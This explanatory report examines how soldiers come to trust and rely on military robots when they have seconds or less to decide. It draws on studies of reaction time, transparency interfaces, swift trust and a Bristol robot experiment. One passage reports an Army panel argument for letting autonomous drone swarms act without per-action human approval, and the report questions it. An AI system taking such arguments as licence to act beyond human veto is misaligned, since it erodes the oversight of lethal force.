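# Predictability and transparency in military robots when people have almost no time to decide

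## What do predictability, transparency and reliance mean for a military robot?

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them for armed forces, under close, loose or, at times, no human direction. Armies use or want such machines for reconnaissance, bomb disposal, carrying supplies, evacuating casualties and clearing buildings. People who work beside a robot often have to respond to what it does before anyone can find out why it did it. Designers can help by making its behaviour easy to foresee (predictability) or by having it show its state, intentions and reasons (transparency). Soldiers learn to foresee a robot's behaviour over hours or months of training, but they have to take in a display within the few seconds when they can still accept or stop an action. Machines can act in milliseconds, and people form first impressions about as fast.

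A ground robot might enter a building ahead of an infantry section of about eight soldiers, stop two metres past the door, turn round and drive back out. The soldiers would be exposed in the street, and their commander would have to either follow the robot away from the door or send people in past it. The robot may have detected a tripwire, lost its radio link, or mistaken its own reflection in a mirror for an obstacle. The *time budget* is the time between the first sign of an event, here the robot's turn, and the last moment at which a response can help. In this example, it might be four seconds. The *veto window* is the part of the time budget in which a person can still stop or override the machine. It may be shorter than the time budget, because an order to carry on into the room is useless once the robot is back in the street.

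### Autonomy as a matter of degree

This robot's autonomy is a matter of degree. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines autonomy as a system's freedom and latitude in how it achieves its goals, and distinguishes it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. A robot with a crude obstacle detector and permission to abandon its mission therefore has considerable autonomy but very little intelligence.

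A robot's degree of autonomy depends on at least three variables, according to Krause (2021) in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*: the command relationship between operator and machine, the kind of decision that people hand over, and how sophisticated and reliable the machine is. If a robot turns at a door, an operator with a joystick two streets away could have steered it, or it could have followed a fixed rule to come back when the signal drops, or a planner could have compared several routes. Krause notes that timescale also matters. The same robot might run unaided for ten seconds behind a thick wall and under remote control for the rest of the day.

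A robot can also have more or less freedom to act than its abilities justify. Krause warns that people may trust a machine too much if it has little ability to cope alone but wide freedom to make minor decisions, and that a capable machine with too little freedom is under-used.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behavior of following the machine's advice or leaving it to act. The commander may distrust the robot and still follow it out, because four seconds leave no time to consult anything else. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of research on military human-machine teams, says researchers measure trust through surveys, brain recordings and people's willingness to take a system's advice, among other methods. A survey answer is weak evidence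 of what a person would do at the door.

The Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, mentions a narrower usage from studies of alarms, in which compliance means acting when the alarm sounds and reliance means taking no precautions while it stays silent. Reliance in the wider sense used here covers both, though the second is easy to miss. In the doorway case, if the robot had driven on into the room, soldiers who walked in behind it would have relied on it just as much as soldiers who followed it out.

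*Calibrated reliance* means relying on a machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by whether the machine is right and how the operator responds. If the robot retreats from a real tripwire, soldiers who follow it out are making proper use of it, while pushing past it is what the literature calls disuse. If the robot retreats from a mirror, following it is misuse and going in is "proper disuse". In a fifth outcome, the operator rightly rejects the machine's plan but substitutes a bad one. For example, a commander might see that it was only a mirror, but send the section in through a window above an open cellar.

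Calibrated reliance is a demanding standard. If nine in ten of the robot's retreats are justified, a section that always follows it will be right nine times in ten without any calibration. To be calibrated, the section must also recognise the one retreat in ten that is unjustified. The commander cannot do this from the robot's overall record and needs more specific information, such as what triggers a retreat or what the robot has just detected.

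People can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is following a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Konaev and colleagues divide the resulting errors into commission, where people act on a wrong cue, and omission, where they overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output although it is more reliable than one's own judgement. The same review cites evidence that people prefer human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better. One bad choice at one door is not enough to establish either, since both terms describe a tendency across many decisions. A section that received its robot that morning has no history of decisions with it. Any confidence the section has in the machine resembles *swift trust*, the provisional trust found among teammates with no shared history.

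### Two meanings of "predictable"

An engineer who calls a military robot predictable may mean that it performs consistently, doing the same thing under the same conditions about as well as it did in testing. A soldier is more likely to mean that people who know the robot can tell beforehand what it will do. Predictability in the soldier's sense depends on the person as well as the machine, so a robot can be predictable in one sense but not the other.

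Suppose the robot reverses whenever its radio signal falls below a fixed threshold. Its behaviour is completely consistent, but soldiers in the street cannot see signal strength, so the retreat surprises them. Conversely, a robot that jams on about half the staircases it meets performs inconsistently, but a trained section can foresee the problem and plan not to send it upstairs. Chen and colleagues mean this kind of knowledge when they write that an operator should know in which terrain an unmanned vehicle tends to be unreliable.

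In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, Holland Michel (2020) pairs predictability with understandability. In short, an AI system should do what people expect, for intelligible reasons. This requires more than consistency, because it depends on what people expect. Spazian and colleagues, who summarise the study, add that neither quality is static or universally measurable, because how well operators can anticipate a system depends on how well they can understand it and on its environment. For example, the programmer who wrote the retreat rule can foresee that the robot will turn when a newly arrived rifleman cannot. Even if both can foresee it in a training village, they may fail to do so in a house full of smoke.

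A predictability score that ignored who was using the robot and where would therefore be of rather little use to the commander. Spazian and colleagues also caution that tests may not cover every problem that a complex system might meet in a complex environment, and that hidden interactions between components, or between several autonomous systems, can produce unintended effects. In *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of Holland Michel's study, UNIDIR complained of too little clarity about how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of either quality.

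A robot can be predictable in the soldier's sense and still be wrong. If it backs away from every mirror, soldiers who have trained with it expect this mistake, so they can look in, see the mirror and carry on. Their reliance on the robot is calibrated without it having to display anything.

### The three-level transparency model

Where soldiers lack that kind of foresight, the robot can supply information about itself. Chen and colleagues define transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Endsley's levels describe an operator's knowledge of the whole situation, while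 the SAT levels describe the information an interface should provide about the machine.

| SAT level | What the interface provides | Message at the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed action | "Leaving building. Next: rear entrance." |
| 2 | Reasoning, with the constraints and opportunities behind it | "Possible wire across hall, 2 m inside. No way round." |
| 3 | Projected outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | "Rear entrance in 3 min, likely to succeed. Wire uncertain: dust on lens." |

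The messages are invented, but the robot resembles the Autonomous Squad Member, a real project described by Chen and colleagues. That robot was meant to accompany soldiers on foot and cope with events such as a sudden firefight. Its interface laid icons over an aerial view of possible routes. A blue icon with a phone mast marked a need for more information about signal strength, a hazard icon could warn that rough terrain might overheat the robot, and a green eye meant that nothing restricted its line of sight. To show uncertainty about the future, the team drew on earlier work that varied an icon's size, opacity or orderliness.

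Chen and colleagues review evidence that people misread numerical probabilities, especially very high and very low ones, and suggest conveying uncertainty with ranges or graphics instead. They also recommend presenting military outcomes as chances of success rather than of failure. Research has found that people take more risks when a choice is presented as one between losses, so the designer's wording can make a commander bolder or more cautious about the same odds.

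Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a time-sensitive situation an operator may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. Omitting level 2 would save the commander a line of reading, but at this door it might be the wrong line to cut, because "possible wire, 2 m inside" is the only claim a soldier can check by looking. The level 3 message includes the uncertainty about the wire but not its possible location.

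Disclosing more information also gives people more to process, so Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise unless good design offsets it. They do not expect trust to rise automatically. A soldier who learns that there is dust on the lens should trust the robot less, which would make the soldier's trust better calibrated.

An *explanation* is a stated reason for a decision. It belongs to level 2 and is only one form of transparency. Another form, *legibility*, needs no screen. It is how quickly an observer can infer the robot's goal from its movement, which roboticists can also write as a formula. If a robot curves early towards the alley, the soldiers can see that it is heading for the rear entrance well before it gets there.

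### Predictable but opaque, explainable but surprising

People can sometimes predict what a robot will do without being able to explain why, or explain its behaviour without being able to predict it. For example, a robot might recognise dangerous doorways with a neural network, a program that has learned from examples and whose internal workings are hard to interpret. Krause notes that even the designers of such "black box" systems may be unable to explain a particular decision. Yet soldiers who have watched the robot at two hundred doors may know that it will not enter any doorway with a cable on the floor. They can predict this without knowing how the network reaches its decision, much as a dog handler can predict a dog's behaviour without knowing any neuroscience.

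Now suppose the robot's planner is made of explicit rules. The robot turns back and displays a complete and correct reason: the battery is at 31 per cent, the return journey requires 30, and the stairs ahead would use 2. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but nobody in the street expected the robot to turn back because nobody was tracking its battery. People who can inspect a robot's rules can't necessarily apply them in their heads, especially when there are many rules and some of the inputs are out of sight.

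The soldiers who know the neural network's habits can respond as soon as the robot turns, while those with the rule-based planner have to read its explanation first and may not finish within the four seconds. The explanation is still useful afterwards. Spazian and colleagues point out that people who assess an operation need to understand why a system behaved as it did, and whether those responsible for using it could reasonably have anticipated the effects.

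Explanations may also distort people's sense of what they can predict. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) conjectures that people who understand something may also feel that it is predictable. If so, a soldier who found the battery message perfectly clear might overestimate how well he could predict the robot's next move. The same effect could inflate ratings in studies that ask people how predictable a robot seemed.

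### A partly verbal dispute

Angelopoulos and colleagues treat predictability, explainability and legibility as parts of transparency, though their experiment varied the three separately. They quote one earlier definition of transparency as "essentially the opposite of unpredictability" and another that defines it as the robot offering explanations of its actions. Definitions also vary in policy writing. The executive summary of *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists predictability and even reliability as dimensions of transparency.

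Whether predictability and transparency can conflict therefore depends partly on what the terms mean. If predictability is part of transparency, making a robot more predictable also makes it more transparent, so there is no trade-off. If transparency means disclosure, a designer can face a choice between a simple retreat rule that soldiers learn in training and a flexible planner that reports its reasons on the spot.

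This report defines predictability and transparency separately. *Predictability* is how well a trained user can foresee what the robot will do in a given situation. *Transparency* is how far the robot lets people see its state, intentions, reasons and expected results. Changing the labels would not remove the practical difficulty. The commander already knows what she learned in training when she reaches the door, but she has to read the robot's message within the same four seconds in which she must act.

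## Why might confidence be needed within milliseconds, and can it form that fast?

The commander at the door had about four seconds. A vehicle crew may have about a third of a second when someone fires a rocket at them from across a square, because a rocket travelling at a steady 300 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time.

People react slowly by comparison. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Influencing the Latency of Simple Reaction Time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as they saw a signal. The average delay was 0.231 seconds, or 0.213 after subtracting equipment lag. The volunteers were expecting the signal and had only one possible response, advantages a vehicle crew can't count on. Even a crew member who reacted as quickly would leave the vehicle's defences only about a tenth of a second to stop the rocket.

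Choosing takes longer. Hyman (1953), in *Stimulus Information as a Determinant of Reaction Time*, found that reaction time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of equally likely signals, n:

reaction time = a + b × log₂ n

With plausible values of 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds for b, telling two signals apart takes 0.35 seconds. The rocket hits after 0.33 seconds, so someone who only had to decide whether the object was a rocket or a bird would answer just after impact. A crew member who heard the launch but didn't see it would have only 0.04 seconds to respond, because the sound takes 0.29 seconds to arrive.

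The machine also uses up part of the time budget, which shortens the veto window:

veto window = distance ÷ speed − time to detect the threat − time to complete the response

If detection and response together take a tenth of a second, the rocket leaves a person 0.23 seconds to veto the response. Someone who needs two seconds to look and decide would have enough time only if the rocket came from at least 630 metres away.

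Slower or more distant threats leave much more time. In the table, active protection means a system that detects an incoming rocket and destroys it close to the vehicle, and a close-in gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. Each time is distance divided by speed, except the robot's, which comes from the doorway example. The speeds and distances are illustrative round figures, not data for particular products.

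| Situation | Assumed event | Time budget | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active protection on a vehicle | Rocket at 300 m/s from 100 m | 0.33 s | Nothing useful after launch; the crew can only switch the system on or off beforehand |
| Close-in naval gun | Missile at 300 m/s, detected at 20 km; gun reaches 2 km | 67 s, with the missile in the gun's range for the last 6.7 s | Check the track and permit or forbid firing; once the gun fires, perhaps stop it |
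| Interception of a long-range drone | Drone at 50 m/s, detected at 5 km | 100 s | Compare sensors, call another post, approve or refuse |
| Defence against a small attack drone | Drone at 30 m/s, noticed at 150 m | 5 s | Take cover, shoot, or stop an automatic gun |
| Robot with an infantry section | Robot turns round inside a doorway | 4 s | Follow it, hold position, or give a practised override command |

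These time budgets are for one threat at a time. If twenty long-range drones arrive together and one operator has to approve each interception, the operator has five seconds per drone instead of 100, and the task resembles the commander's at the door.

### What "milliseconds" can mean

People who say that soldiers must trust a machine within milliseconds may mean one of three situations. A soldier may meet an unfamiliar robot and form an instant impression of it. A machine may act in milliseconds under a permission that people gave it hours earlier. Or a person may have several seconds to veto an action, even though the time feels instantaneous.

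The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system decides whether to arm it before entering a street, perhaps after checking that no soldiers on foot are close enough for debris to hit them. A crew that arms it for a six-hour patrol has in effect approved every launch in those six hours. Their confidence can no longer influence any single interception, so it has to be justified for all of them together, including the ones they would have refused if they had had time to look. It has to be based on evidence available before the patrol starts, which comes from tests, training and fault reports.

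Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reports a blunt argument for machine speed from an unnamed speaker at a panel US Army Futures Command hosted in 2020. The speaker described simulations in which soldiers commanded swarms of highly autonomous drones and ground robots but kept interrupting them. The simulations were part of a programme run by the Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If a robot had to send a picture and wait for a person to look at it and press a button, the speaker said, that would be "an eternity at machine speed", and the slower side would lose.

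This is surely right in a duel between two machines that notice each other at the same moment. But the panel gave no measured times, and the simulated world was, as Breaking Defense noted, radically simpler than a real battlefield. The argument is also about the delay caused by asking permission for each shot, so it supports giving permission earlier but leaves open how soldiers could know that the machine deserves it. The same article gives another reason for advance permission that has little to do with speed: a robot that must ask before acting can do nothing when the enemy jams its radio, however much time it has.

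Official documents are less specific. Krause quotes British doctrine that expects "high tempo through automation and autonomy" in bounded, fast-moving situations, and reports the US Defense Department's view that autonomy becomes more valuable as missions become faster, more complex and more dangerous. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of research by a UK–US defence programme, concerns users who meet a coalition partner's AI for the first time, or whose own system keeps learning during an operation. It recommends systems that reveal what they know and what they do not. It gives no figure for "rapid", and learning a system's limitations in this way sounds more like a matter of minutes or days than milliseconds.

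Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) write in *Trust equals less death*, an interview study from the University of Southampton, that much defence work is so urgent that people may need to deploy a system "without the user pausing to think" whether they trust it to work. They make this claim in their introduction to motivate the study, and the interviews did not establish it.

None of these statements is based on a measurement of how soldiers rely on a fielded robot over milliseconds. More broadly, Krause describes trust within military human-machine teams as significantly under-researched.

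### Impressions in a tenth of a second

People do form some impressions that quickly. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First Impressions*, showed people photographs of unfamiliar faces for 100 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds or a full second, and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness and competence. Judgements after 100 milliseconds correlated strongly with those that other people made with no time limit. Longer exposure did not significantly improve the correlation, but it did make people more confident in their judgements.

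The experiment compared participants' judgments with other people's opinions of the same photographs. It therefore shows that a tenth of a second is enough to form the impression one would have formed anyway, but it did not test whether the people pictured were trustworthy. The growth in confidence is also a little worrying, because it suggests that a soldier's feeling of certainty may not track the evidence.

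The nearest equivalent for robots is on a scale of seconds. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of robots they had never encountered, playing each video only once. In separate scenarios, a robot asked the viewer to follow it out of a building during a fire alarm, to show identification, or to unplug the internet cable of a cleaning robot that had supposedly malfunctioned. The two robots were TIAGo, which is semi-humanoid, and a Turtlebot, which is essentially a box on wheels.

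In the fire, 93 per cent of viewers said they would follow TIAGo, against 79 per cent for the box. The box did better with the other requests. For the cable, 88 per cent said they would comply with the box and 66 per cent with TIAGo. For identification, 38 per cent would comply with the box and 25 per cent with TIAGo. Some people said they would follow TIAGo because its broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or guide. Others found the box cute and unthreatening, and one person was reminded of the little robots in *Star Wars*. These are understandable reactions to an unfamiliar robot, but they are not evidence that it can lead people to an exit.

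In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2023) varied how humanlike a task partner looked and how long it took to act, from 1 to 20 seconds. The partner's appearance affected people's trust in it but not their reliance on it. Longer waits reduced both, and a second experiment with a robot in the same room confirmed the effect of waiting. A robot that hesitates at the door for good reasons may therefore lose the section's confidence before it has made any mistake.

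People's brains respond to a machine's errors before people could report noticing them. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) recorded the brain activity of 21 people who watched computer algorithms perform a simple visual task. An error produced a negative signal and then a positive one within a few hundred milliseconds. Only the positive signal differed between reliable and unreliable algorithms, and it correlated with how much people said they trusted the algorithms.

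In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017) had a robot choose between two targets while a person watched, and used this kind of signal from the watcher's brain to correct the robot's choice. But the watcher knew which target was right, and the people watching the algorithms could also see the correct answer. The soldiers in the street cannot see whether there is a wire in the hall, so if the robot wrongly turns back, their brains have no visible error to detect. They may well be startled, but a retreat that saved their lives would startle them just as much.

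Slower measures of trust may not show when it changes. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), 65 people could use a slider to rate their trust in a simulated robot arm whenever they liked. Their trust and the arm's performance explained little about when they moved the slider, although they said afterwards that the robot's progress was their main reason. If a slider that is always available doesn't show when trust changes, a questionnaire after the mission can't show what happened in the first half second.

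### Why an impression is not evidence of reliability

Suppose two robots of the same model stand at the door, one with current software and one with a version that mistakes mirrors for obstacles. They look identical, and a soldier forms the same impression of each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what that impression is worth:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this impression if the robot is reliable ÷ chance of it if the robot is unreliable)

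The two chances are equal here, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. In other cases, a robot's appearance can be somewhat informative. A cracked lens or a missing wheel is a bad sign, and a robot with no arm cannot open doors. But many of the faults that matter most to the section, such as bad software or a training village that differs too much from the real street, are invisible from outside.

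Watching the robot work is better evidence, but it accumulates slowly. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment as showing that operators adjust their trust to a machine's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, with accuracy depending on how clear the feedback is. This summary is second-hand and deserves some caution, but even if it is right, 20 interactions reveal little about rare failures. A robot that fails one time in seven, with each attempt independent of the others, still has a nearly 5 per cent chance, or (6/7)²⁰, of completing 20 runs without a fault. A section of soldiers could therefore have good reason to trust a robot after 20 clean runs and still see it fail on the next.

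### What swift trust borrows

Soldiers who have no history with a robot can judge it by more than its looks. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and Kramer, 1996) describes how swift trust works among people who have to cooperate at once. A wounded soldier has no evidence about an unfamiliar medic, but he accepts treatment because he has quite a lot of evidence about medics in general. An army trained the medic and presumably would not have issued the armband to someone who failed the course.

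Haring and colleagues later applied the idea to robots. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) summarises swift trust in a robot as drawing on the surroundings, the person's tendency to trust, surface cues such as appearance, and "imported information". This last term covers anything people bring with them, such as stereotypes about robots, certificates, the supplier's reputation, or experience with something similar.

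Imported information can be good evidence. Suppose nine in ten reliable robots would pass a field trial, but only two in ten unreliable ones would. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a robot is reliable by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A section that received its robot this morning can use this result even if none of its soldiers attended the trial. The result loses much of its value if the manufacturer has changed the software since then, or if the trial was in clear air and the section is facing smoke.

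Reputation seems to influence people at a first meeting. In another of their pilot studies, Weerawardhana and colleagues asked 50 people online whether they would obey an unfamiliar robot, and then whether they would if a relevant specialist, such as a fire marshal or security guard, had deployed it. The share willing to hand over identification rose from 26 to 38 per cent, and the share willing to unplug the cable rose from 32 to 44 per cent. The deployer's relevant expertise and good reputation persuaded people more than its non-profit status. One participant pointed out that the robot's claim about who had sent it could be false, which is also a problem for armies whose enemies capture equipment.

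In the fire scenario the specialist made almost no difference, because 94 per cent would have followed the robot anyway. Some said they didn't know where else to go. Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that people who feel they have no real choice may comply without trusting the robot. The same applies to the commander who follows her robot away from the door.

Young soldiers may have little relevant experience to draw on. Roughly three in four of the 357 cadets in a Modern War Institute report had never used a robot in military training. Most thought they could complete a task with one, but they tended to see it as a tool more than a teammate. The Buccino Leadership Institute's *Beyond the Code* warns that soldiers who have not trained with a robot may hesitate to use it under pressure, and recommends repeated exposure in low-risk training. A unit without that exposure would have to rely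 more on the manufacturer's reputation or on orders from above.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, criticises work on swift trust for relying on theoretical models without empirical validation. One of the few experiments to put strangers together with real, moving robots took place in a former department store in Bristol.

### Three minutes of silence in Bristol

Over four days in December 2023, Milivojevic and colleagues recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter. About two thirds of the 22 had no experience with robots, and the rest had only a little. Each participant played a firefighter checking a burnt building for gas leaks, helped by two small wheeled robots, one carrying a red flag and the other a blue one. Two experimenters secretly drove the robots, which appeared to be autonomous, and nobody in the interviews voiced any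 suspicion.

Participants walked around an area of about 200 square metres and scanned ten codes with a tablet. Five codes marked safe valves and earned one point each. The other five marked damaged pipes and were worth five points each, but to earn them the participant had to call a robot and wait while it pointed its camera at a second code for ten seconds.

Communications worked throughout for half the participants and failed from the third minute to the sixth for the other half. During the failure, the tablet reported a possible communications problem and, whenever the participant called for help, replied that the robot was unavailable. The robots kept following their planned routes. When the failure ended, the tablet reported that communications were back, and the robots responded to calls again.

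Everyone completed a 14-item trust questionnaire before and after the mission. The first followed a briefing and a hands-on demonstration, so it measured trust after some minutes of acquaintance. After the mission, people who had experienced the interruption trusted the robots significantly less than those who had not (p < 0.01). The exact significance level should be treated with some caution, because the overall test counted the before and after ratings as 44 separate observations, although each pair came from one person. A cleaner comparison used the change in each person's answers to two extra questions, about whether the robots had integrity and acted as part of the team. Both ratings changed significantly more for the worse among people who had lost contact.

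Behaviour changed as well:

| Average per participant | Communications intact | Communications interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the two robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Codes scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Joint inspections with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

The difference in joint inspections was not statistically significant. People whose trust had suffered went back to the robots once they could, and finished nearly all the shared work. This illustrates why trust and reliance should be measured separately, but participants who wanted the points had to use a robot. A military section that can send a soldier through the door instead might not return to its robot so readily.

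In the interviews, participants explained the same silence in very different ways. Some suspected a signal fault, some supposed that the robots had more important work, and others thought them rude or selfish. One said they first doubted whether the robots were working properly, then began to doubt their integrity after three or four unanswered calls. Most thought that proper communication or an explanation could repair trust, but some who regained trust said it did not return to its original level. One participant put theirs at about half of what it had been, because the robot had now shown it could cut out for a long time.

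Several people also drew on typical sources of swift trust, relying on the university's reputation or on how well made the robots looked. First-hand impressions could mislead them, too. One participant thought the blue robot moved at almost half the speed of the red one, although the hardware was identical and their speeds were similar. People nevertheless worked more with the blue robot, apparently because it happened to start in the same direction as they did.

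The experiment is at most suggestive for soldiers, because it was small, nobody was in danger, and the interruption lasted 180 seconds, about 500 times longer than the rocket's flight. It does show that provisional trust in unfamiliar robots fell within a single short mission, after a failure that the tablet had announced.

### Using a system without a pause

The Southampton interviews come closer to military practice. Over a year, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed ten people in defence and security for about an hour each, including an Army major with combat experience, a helicopter pilot, engineers, human-factors specialists and a counter-terrorism policing official. The ten volunteers, whom a research director helped to recruit, are not a representative sample of the armed forces, but they can describe how someone might come to use a machine without stopping to ask whether it will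 work.

One way to gain confidence quickly is to trust on command. A respondent with a long Air Force career described trust passing down the chain of command, with people trusting something because they are told to. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard call this complete, unquestioning confidence "absolute trust". They found it more among less senior people, who tended to work on land and had been trained to act on orders. Whether this trust is justified depends on how much the superior knows about the machine.

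Others had built confidence through use. The Army major said that it takes large field exercises to understand a system's limitations. A respondent who works with underwater vehicles said that trust grew as a vehicle repeated the same behaviour in the same conditions, and fell at even slight variations. This person also admitted treating the vehicles like sheepdogs, as if they had some basic intuition, despite knowing how they were programmed. So even long experience does not remove the kind of impression a newcomer forms at first sight.

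Pilots and others with more control over their own work tended to trust themselves first. They wanted to know how a machine fails and what they could do about it, so they could take over. This attitude suits a pilot who has several seconds and working controls. It would not help the vehicle crew facing the rocket, whose last chance to step in comes before anyone fires.

A human-factors engineer gave a less reassuring reason for not pausing, which is that people who are very tired and overloaded find it quite nice to go along with the system. An exhausted operator who immediately accepts a recommendation looks much the same as one who does so after months of testing the machine. The difference would show only when the machine was wrong and there was still time to stop it.

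## How do predictability and transparency compete when time is short?

The commander at the door has four seconds to decide, and reading the robot's message could take most of them. A designer can avoid that delay by making the robot simple enough for her to predict, but a simple robot can handle fewer situations. A robot can also show its goal by how it moves, but the movement that reveals the goal soonest is often not the one she would expect, and an enemy across the street can see it too.

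### The time it takes to read a reason

Suppose the robot's screen shows the message "Possible wire across hall, two metres inside. No way round. Lens dusty." At 240 words a minute, an ordinary silent reading speed, the commander needs 3 seconds to read these 12 words. The commander then has to choose between following the robot, holding position and ordering it back in.

The Hick–Hyman law, which also applied to the crew facing the rocket, gives a rough time for that choice:

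RT = a + b log₂(n)

Here a is the reaction time (RT) with only one alternative, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n, the number of alternatives. The term log₂(n) measures information in bits, which is one bit for two alternatives and two bits for four. The course notes *Decision-making I* credit Hick (1952) with the same finding as Hyman.

The button-pressing experiment described earlier suggests that a is about 0.21 seconds. Hick found that people gained information at roughly five bits a second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds, slightly more than the 0.15 assumed for the rocket. A choice between three actions then takes 0.21 + 0.2 × 1.58, or 0.53 seconds. The commander finishes deciding after about 3.5 seconds, which leaves half a second for her to give the order and the robot to carry it out. Even this estimate assumes she was already looking at the screen when the robot turned,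 and reads at her usual speed in a street where someone may shoot at her.

Simpler signals are much faster:

| Signal from the robot | Information | Time from signal to response |
|---|---|---|
| One tone with one drilled response | None beyond "now" | 0.21 s |
| Light with two colours | 1 bit | 0.41 s |
| Four distinct tones | 2 bits | 0.61 s |
| Twelve-word message, then a choice of three actions | Far more than 2 bits | 3.5 s |

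A red light could mean that the robot has detected a threat, and an amber one that it has a fault. The light is enough for a commander to decide whether to keep her soldiers out of a building, but it doesn't show where the threat is. Soldiers also need training to read it. Without that training, a rifleman would see the red light but not know what it meant.

To explain the logarithm, Usher, Olami and McClelland propose a model in which evidence for each alternative builds up separately until one reaches a threshold. With more alternatives, a wrong one is more likely to be ahead at any moment. To stay equally accurate, people have to raise the threshold roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so they take longer to decide. If they leave the threshold where it is, they make more mistakes. Hick's volunteers did something similar when they deliberately answered a ten-way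 choice faster and accepted more errors. A commander with no time to finish the message can also decide early, but she loses some of the accuracy that the message was supposed to provide.

The law has exceptions. Practice weakens the effect, as does a natural match between signal and response. In *Effects of directional uncertainty on visually-guided joystick pointing*, Berryhill, Kveraga and Hughes found that people pointing a joystick at a target slowed only slightly as the number of possible positions rose from two to eight. Eye movements towards a target don't slow at all with more alternatives. A spot of light projected by a robot onto the suspected wire might therefore direct soldiers' eyes to it faster than any sentence could, although the experiment did not involve robots.

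Reading time also grows with the number of machines. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) put one operator in charge of four groups of 200 simulated drones each. Reading a 12-word message from every drone would take 40 minutes. Operators did better with a display that summarised each group than with one that showed every drone.

### When is an explanation worth the delay?

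An explanation can delay every decision, but it prevents harm only when the robot is wrong and the explanation helps someone notice in time. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the robot is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and soldiers catch 20 per cent of its errors without an explanation and 60 per cent with one. The explanation then prevents harm in

0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.04, or 4 per cent of cases.

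If a harmful delay is as bad as an uncaught error, the explanation is worth having only if the delay causes harm in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. For a robot that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent. Explanations therefore justify less delay when the robot is more reliable.

The two harms need not be equal. If walking into a tripwire is ten times as bad as standing in the street for three more seconds, the 4 per cent threshold becomes 40 per cent. More generally, an explanation pays when

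e × (c₁ − c₀) × H > d × D

where e is the robot's error rate, c₀ and c₁ are the shares of errors that soldiers catch without and with an explanation, H is the harm from an uncaught error, d is the share of cases in which the delay does harm, and D is how bad that harm is.

This calculation assumes that explanations never lead soldiers to reject good advice. But a commander who reads "lens dusty" might dismiss a warning about a real wire. If explanations cause soldiers to reject 2 per cent of the robot's correct decisions, and each rejection is as harmful as an uncaught error, the benefit falls from 4 per cent to 2.2 per cent. For the robot with a 1 per cent error rate, rejecting about one correct decision in 250 would cancel the benefit.

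Training changes the result as well:

| Case | Errors caught without explanation | Errors caught with explanation | Break-even share of harmful delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot wrong 10% of the time | 20% | 60% | 4% |
| Same robot, 2% of correct decisions wrongly rejected | 20% | 60% | 2.2% |
| Same robot, well-trained section, no wrong rejections | 40% | 60% | 2% |
| Robot wrong 1% of the time, no wrong rejections | 20% | 60% | 0.4% |

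A section of soldiers that already knows the robot has trouble with mirrors catches more errors on its own, so an explanation adds less. In the simplest case, predictability and transparency compete because each reduces the value of the other.

Soldiers may watch a robot complete 20 training runs without seeing a rare fault. When one appears in the street, the robot's explanation may be their only clue, even though an explanation would have wasted their time at nearly every other door.

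A robot that could detect when it was likely to be wrong could avoid much of that waste. Suppose a robot has a 10 per cent error rate, and four fifths of its errors occur in the fifth of cases that it marks as doubtful. If it explains itself only in those cases, the explanations still prevent harm in 3.2 per cent of all cases, and they are worth having as long as the delay does harm in fewer than 16 per cent of the doubtful ones. But the robot would not explain an error that it made with high confidence, and the robot at the mirror may be highly confident that it has found an obstacle.

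### A path that surprises in order to inform

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictable and legible movement differ and can conflict. Movement is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it helps someone who does not yet know the goal work it out. This sense of "predictable" is narrower than a soldier's, because it concerns only the path and takes the goal as known.

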